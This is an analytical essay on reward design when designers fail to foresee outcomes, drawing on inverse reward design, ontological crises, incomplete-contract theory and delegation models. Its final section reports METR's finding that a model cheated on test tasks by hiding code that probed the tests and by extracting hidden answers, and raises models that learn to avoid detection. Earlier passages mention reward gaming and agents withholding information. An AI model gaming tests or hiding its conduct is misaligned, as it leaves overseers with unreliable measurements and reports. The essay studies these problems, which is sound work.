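In the models of learning agents, every hidden action has a reward before the agent discovers it. For a real system, a designer has to write the reward function, and she may be as unaware of the action or its outcome as the agent is. On some accounts, Hal has no ranking of phone z, but a reward function cannot leave such a gap, because the agent needs a number for every outcome it compares.

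Suppose a designer is writing rewards for a delivery robot that faces a single choice. She thinks of two bad outcomes, a late parcel and a damaged parcel, and gives them −1 and −10. It never occurs to her that the robot could hand the parcel to a passer-by, and her program gives 0 to anything she has not listed:

| Outcome | Her rewards | The same rewards with 20 added to both |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel is late | −1 | 19 |
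| The parcel is damaged | −10 | 10 |
| A passer-by gets the parcel (not listed) | 0 | 0 |

Giving the parcel away is the robot's best option under the first set of rewards and its worst under the second. Both sets represent the same opinion about the outcomes the designer thought of. In each, a late parcel is 9 units better than a damaged one, so she would also make the same choices between gambles that involve only those two outcomes. The zero on a utility scale is a convention, like the zero on the Celsius scale, so a reward of 0 has meaning only relative to the other rewards.

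In a task with many steps, the designer can't always add a constant to the reward for each step without changing what the robot prefers. If each step earns −1, the robot prefers two steps to five, because −2 is more than −5. If she adds 20 to the reward for each step, two steps earn 38 and five earn 95, so the robot now prefers to take longer.

She could choose a default that moves with the scale, such as the average of the known rewards. The average is −5.5 for the first set and 14.5 for the second, so giving the parcel away always ranks between the other two outcomes. But she has never judged it better than damaging the parcel. No number can represent her lack of a view, because any number is above, below or equal to each of the other rewards. A numerical reward function is therefore always complete, even if its designer's preferences are incomplete.

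Designers more often reward features of an outcome than list outcomes one by one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a robot rewarded for each box it carries across a room. It trained without obstacles, but now a vase of water stands in its way. The reward function has no term for vases, so two trips that deliver the same boxes earn the same reward whether or not the vase survives. This is indifference in the strict sense, so if the function also rewards speed, the robot will knock the vase over to take a slightly shorter route. The designer, however, never judged a broken vase to be as good as an intact one.

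Learned reward functions can be even less predictable. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer who trains a robot's perception system to recognise grass and dirt, and bases the rewards on its output. When the robot encounters lava, the system produces a meaningless classification, and the reward for crossing the lava could be anything.

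### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the robot should treat Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants. They call the task of working back from the written rewards to the intended ones *inverse reward design*. The robot assumes that Alice wrote a function that leads to good behaviour, by her own intended standard, in the environment she had in mind. If w stands for the written rewards and w\* for the intended ones, the probability that she writes w is:

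P(w given w\*) ∝ exp(β × the average intended reward of the behaviour that w produces in training)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a higher β represents a more reliable designer. The robot then applies Bayes's rule to find the probability of each w\* given w.

For example, suppose the training map offers two routes to a target, one with three steps of dirt and one with three steps of grass. Dirt is worth −1 a step, and the robot thinks it equally likely that Alice intends grass to be worth −2 or 0. She can write one of two functions, and she picks the one that sends the robot over the dirt. With β = 1, the probability that she does this is:

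- e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁶), or about 0.95, if she intends grass to be worth −2;
- e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁰), or about 0.05, if she intends it to be worth 0.

The robot is now 95% sure that she wants it to avoid grass.

The same calculation gives the robot no information about lava. Neither route crosses any, so Alice was equally likely to write this function whether she intended lava to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The robot keeps its initial probabilities for those three values, even if the written function gives lava a 0.

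### Why uncertainty does not make the agent careful

A robot that is unsure about the value of lava may still walk straight into it. Suppose path A is ten steps of dirt at −1 each, and path B is four steps of dirt and four of ground that never appeared in training. The written function gives the unseen ground a 0. The robot thinks its true value is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10 a step:

| True value of the unseen ground, per step | Path A | Path B |
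|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | −44 |
| 0 | −10 | −4 |
| 10 | −10 | 36 |
| Average | −10 | −4 |

A robot that takes the written function literally chooses B, since −4 is more than −10. A robot that is uncertain about the reward function and maximises expected reward also chooses B, as long as the average value of the unseen ground is above −1.5 a step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the expected reward is the same as planning with the average reward function, so uncertainty around that average doesn't affect the choice.

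The robot chooses A only if its decision rule is cautious, for example if it compares the worst cases, which are −10 for A and −44 for B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a rule of this kind, but the choice it produces again depends on an arbitrary zero. If the robot measures each path relative to B, then B is always worth 0, while A is worth 34, −6 or −46, depending on the unseen ground. A now has the lower worst case, so the robot takes B. If it measures both paths relative to A, it takes A.

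Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that "rewards need a reference point", and they compare several. If the reference is the robot's starting position, a very unsure robot tends to stay where it is. If the reference is its typical experience in training, it tries to repeat that experience. Using training experience worked best in their preliminary comparison, probably because the test maps closely resembled the training maps, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Choosing a reference point means assuming something about what is safe, and that assumption can be wrong, as when a robot stays put after stopping on a railway line.

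The main experiment used a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector and instead received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Robots that combined inverse reward design with caution entered the lava less often than robots that took the written rewards literally. All the methods did worse when the written rewards depended on a classifier for the familiar terrains, because the classifier could mistake a lava square for the target.

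The cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold, and it can only be cautious about differences it can detect. Alice may have forgotten lava, but for the method to work, the robot's 50 numbers must be different there, and the reward functions it considers must include a reasonable approximation to the one she intended. The method therefore depends on the awareness of whoever chooses what the robot can observe and which reward functions it starts with, rather than on the designer's.

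*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a follow-up method that lets the designer write a separate reward function for each of several environments. The robot treats each function as further evidence. Writing separate functions is easier than finding one that works everywhere, and it gives the designer more chances to think of things that matter. But the robot still learns nothing about lava if none of the environments contains it.

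All these methods assume that there is an intended reward for the robot to infer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the true reward function as one that the designer "knows implicitly". This is reasonable for lava because Alice's unawareness of it is of the mildest kind. She understands what lava is and would object to it at once if anyone mentioned it. It is much less clear whether she has an implicit value for something she has no concept of, just as it is unclear whether Hal has a hidden ranking of z. If she doesn't, nothing in her mind determines the number the robot is estimating, and its answer would reflect only the probabilities it started with.

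### When the agent changes its model of the world

The robot in Lavaland meets new terrain but keeps describing the world in the same way. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that replaces its whole *ontology*, the set of states and objects in its model of the world. Suppose the agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its designer defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and its goal would then no longer have a clear meaning.

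An agent could avoid this problem by valuing only its own sensory inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. But designers usually care about the world outside the agent, and an agent that values its inputs may find ways to manipulate them.

De Blanc's solution is to translate each new state into a mixture of old ones and carry the old values across. In the example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A program searches for the translation that lets each model predict the other's movements and sensor readings as well as possible. The best result from ten runs was roughly this:

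| Location in the new model | Matching location in the old model | Value if the old locations were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |

With the agent's actual goal, only the right-hand end has any value, and the translation keeps it that way.

This method does not depend on the zero point. Each new value is a weighted average of old ones, so adding 20 to every old value adds 20 to every new one. But averaging also means that no new state can be better than the best old state or worse than the worst, which is a strong assumption about discoveries. Karni and Vierø's patient, for example, can fear an unnamed side effect more than any consequence she knows of.

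The translation depends only on how the agent can move and what it can sense. If the extra location held something the designer would treasure, the location's value would not rise unless that thing changed the agent's movements or sensor readings. De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt, since it is impractical for large models and applies only to models with finitely many states. He leaves open the harder question of how an agent should extend a utility function that covers only some of the states in its model.

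### Contracts that cannot name every case

Economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract in which a *principal* hires an *agent* to act for her and specifies what the agent will receive. A *complete* contract would specify the right payment for every action in every state of the world, which is rarely possible. For example, a buyer who promises 200 dollars for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday may not specify what happens if the peas arrive rotten or a hurricane destroys the crop.

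Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons for such gaps, and only some involve unawareness. The parties may fail to think of a contingency, but they may also find it too expensive to write down or impossible to prove in court. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models. A complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible input-output pair, and there are far too many. This obstacle differs from unawareness, because a designer might fully understand any one of those outputs if she saw it.

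Maskin and Tirole (1999) prove in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that parties who cannot describe future contingencies can sometimes do as well as if they could. Suppose a buyer and a seller will trade one of two goods not yet invented. They expect one to be worth 10 to the buyer and cost the seller 4, and the other to be worth 7 and cost 5. They cannot name the better good today, but they can agree to trade whichever good is worth 10 and costs 4, at a price of 7. The contract must include a procedure that gives both of them a reason to identify that good truthfully once the goods exist.

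The theorem requires that the parties can assign probabilities to their future payoffs and that both learn which state has occurred before anyone acts. They must also commit not to renegotiate, although the result can survive renegotiation if they are risk-averse. The best contract they could write with full descriptions must give them the same utilities in any two states that differ only in ways that do not affect their preferences. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, stresses that other causes of incompleteness may remain even when indescribable contingencies do no harm.

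A principal in this theorem does not need to conceive of the goods, but she needs accurate probabilities for how much she will value them. Karni and Vierø require less of their patient, whose value for "none of the above" may just express fear. A designer with naive unawareness could not meet the theorem's condition, because she would give no probability to payoffs from outcomes she does not suspect are possible.

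Timing is a further obstacle to applying the theorem to rewards. The buyer and seller choose the good after they have seen it. A designer who fixes a reward function before deployment has no such opportunity, and a robot's sensors cannot detect "the outcome I would value at 10". The theorem would apply better to a robot that stops when it meets something new and waits for the designer to judge it.

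Contracts between people also work because they include unwritten terms. If a person is paid for each box she carries and a vase appears in her path, she walks around it because she expects that if she broke it, she would have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the law and shared customs fill the gap in her contract, so her employer never has to think of vases. They conjecture that any robust way of aligning artificial agents with human aims will also need to draw on norms outside the reward function.

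They do not think designers could simply write these norms down. Breaking the vase might be right if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people need urgently, unless those people regard the vase as sacred. The robot would have to find out what a particular community's norms imply on a particular occasion. This proposal requires less awareness from the designer than any other here, but it requires more of the robot, which must notice the vase and know whom or what to consult. It also works best for things that people already have norms about; early industrialists, for example, could not have relied on custom to decide how to weigh a greenhouse effect.

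Someone else could settle such cases after they arise. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, mention a procedure by Herweg and Schmidt in which a neutral arbitrator deals with design flaws that a seller reveals, even though the original contract doesn't describe them. The arbitrator must be able to verify the flaws, and Francetich and Schipper note that parties to real contracts often disagree about such matters.

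### Permitting actions or forbidding them

A principal can also limit what her agent may do. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study a principal who is unaware of some of the available actions. She can list either the actions she permits or the ones she forbids. The two lists would be equivalent if she knew every action. But if she lists only what is forbidden, the agent is free to take any action she hasn't thought of. A list of permitted actions prevents this.

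A designer makes a similar choice when she sets the default reward. In the delivery robot example, a default of 0 works like a list of forbidden actions when her rewards are −1 and −10, because the robot prefers anything she left out. When her rewards are 19 and 10, the same default works like a list of permitted actions. A low default is therefore safer when unforeseen outcomes are bad, but it also makes the robot avoid good ones.

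The comparison fails when there are too many actions to list. Rong and colleagues' walking robot has billions of possible movements, so its designers could permit them only in groups. One permitted group might be "carry the box across the room", which includes carrying it straight through the vase. A list protects the designer only if she can describe the permitted actions precisely enough to exclude cases she has not thought of.

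Auster and Pavoni assume that the principal fully understands any action as soon as the agent reveals it. The agent can therefore influence what she permits by choosing what to reveal. Suppose a purchasing manager always prefers more expensive products than head office does. If head office knew every product, it would allow prices up to 50. The manager reveals products that cost up to 40 and one that costs 55, and hides everything in between. Head office must either cap prices at 40, which may be too low for demanding jobs, or allow 55. Under conditions that Auster and Pavoni specify, an agent gains by hiding moderate options and revealing more extreme ones.

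In a related survey of about 1,400 Italian investors, those who knew less about finance reported that advisers had offered them fewer products, and they saw these products as more extreme. This fits the model, although the data are the investors' own reports, and advisers might offer beginners simpler menus for other reasons.

Head office could let the manager ask for permission to buy other products later. Auster and Pavoni identify conditions under which this clause benefits head office, holding the manager's initial disclosure fixed. But the clause also gives the manager a reason to disclose less at the start and reveal the rest at a convenient moment. It would suit an artificial agent that can describe a proposed action to its designer, provided she can judge the action from the description.

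### Will the agent reveal what the principal is missing?

In one of Piermont's examples, an employer hid a useful programming language from Hal. When the principal is less aware than the agent, the agent may instead have something to hide. In *Iterated Revelation*, Piermont (2023) asks how a principal could persuade a better-informed expert to reveal everything.

The example has an investor and a broker. The exchange rate may turn out to be favourable or unfavourable, with equal probability, but the investor does not conceive of changes in the exchange rate. He can therefore only choose one of three assets for both cases:

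| | Asset 1 | Asset 2 | Asset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's payoff, favourable rate | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Investor's payoff, unfavourable rate | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Broker's payoff, either rate | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Asset 2 has the highest average for the investor, so he chooses it. If the broker tells him about exchange rates, he can write better contracts:

| Contract | Investor's average | Broker's average |
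|---|---|---|
| Asset 2 at either rate | 3 | 2 |
| Asset 1 if the rate is favourable, asset 2 if not | 5 | 1 |
| Asset 3 if the rate is favourable, asset 2 if not | 4 | 3 |

The investor would prefer the second contract, but it would leave the broker worse off than before, so she keeps quiet. In Piermont's solution, the investor promises to replace the old contract only if the broker agrees. The investor then has to choose a contract that gives her at least 2, and the best one for him is the third. Piermont's paper prints a different contract as the answer, but with the example's payoffs, that contract would give the investor an average of only 2.

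The process can continue for several rounds, until the broker has nothing more to reveal. Piermont proves that any scheme that leads to full revelation is equivalent to one of this kind. A principal who cannot commit to honoring the expert's veto therefore cannot guarantee full revelation.

If the investor wants to do as well as possible in the worst case, he can choose each contract as if the broker had nothing further to reveal, without knowing what he is missing. But he has to know how much each asset pays on average across the cases he cannot distinguish. He could learn this from a long record of past returns, even if he did not know why they varied. Piermont also assumes that a revelation never changes the value of a contract the investor could already write. This excludes ideas that overturn the investor's understanding, like the change of ontology that de Blanc describes.

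The veto is much less attractive for a designer. She would have to promise to replace a reward function only if the agent does at least as well by its existing one, even if the existing one is a mistake. OpenAI once trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and the boat circled around targets without finishing the race. Under the veto, the designer could correct the rewards only in ways that let the boat keep scoring at least as many points. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider the related possibility that designers might in effect have to buy out a powerful agent that could resist changes to its rewards.

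Francetich and Schipper show that the agent's incentives also depend on what kind of thing the principal has missed. In their model, a buyer wants to order some quantity of a product from a supplier. Only the supplier knows how much each unit costs him, and the buyer is unaware of some possible costs. He can tell her about them before she offers any contracts:

- If she is unaware only of higher costs, every supplier who has such costs tells her, because otherwise she would offer him nothing he could accept.
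- If she is unaware only of lower costs, no supplier tells her.

An example illustrates the second result. If the buyer thinks costs are at least 3 a unit, any contract she expects a supplier to accept pays at least 3 a unit. A supplier whose real cost is 1 can take that contract and earn at least 2 a unit, and he would gain nothing by telling her that production can cost less.

Suppliers whose costs the buyer already knew were possible may also want to mention higher ones, since their own costs then look better. With three possible costs, they always do. But with more, the buyer may come to expect high costs so strongly that she no longer designs a contract for these suppliers.

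When the buyer learns of new costs, she keeps the old probability ratios, as in reverse Bayesianism, but only among the costs she cannot rule out. The supplier's decision to mention new costs is also evidence, so she needs to understand his incentives as well as the costs. A designer could make a similar inference about an artificial agent that chooses what to reveal in order to increase its own reward. The designer might then expect the agent to reveal why a task is harder than she thought, but not to reveal a shortcut that earns the reward with less effort. The inference does not apply to an agent whose reports do not depend on how they affect its reward.

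### Cheating on a test

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found a large gap between what a test rewards and what its designers want. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had given OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*, the time people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the set had over 100 tasks, each taking people between a few minutes and a whole day.

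The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends enormously on how METR scores such attempts:

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
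|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. It also thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

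The behaviour is the same in every row, and only the scoring rule differs. An agent trained to maximise the score in the last row would have an incentive to cheat. But METR used the scores to measure the model, so we cannot tell from the results which rewards OpenAI used in training or why the model cheated.

The cheating also doesn't show that the task designers were unaware of anything. METR has a definition of cheating and looks for it, and some of the strategies broke the stated rules. A designer can foresee an exploit and still fail to prevent it, because closing every loophole takes too much work or because a program cannot reliably distinguish cheating from honest work. The particular trick may be new to her even if she knows the general type.

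Unawareness affects detection more directly. METR can mark an attempt as a failure only if it recognises the cheating, so an attempt that used a trick nobody at METR could recognise would count as a success by default. METR could also become more worried if future models misbehave much less often in its tests, because the models may have learned to avoid detection.
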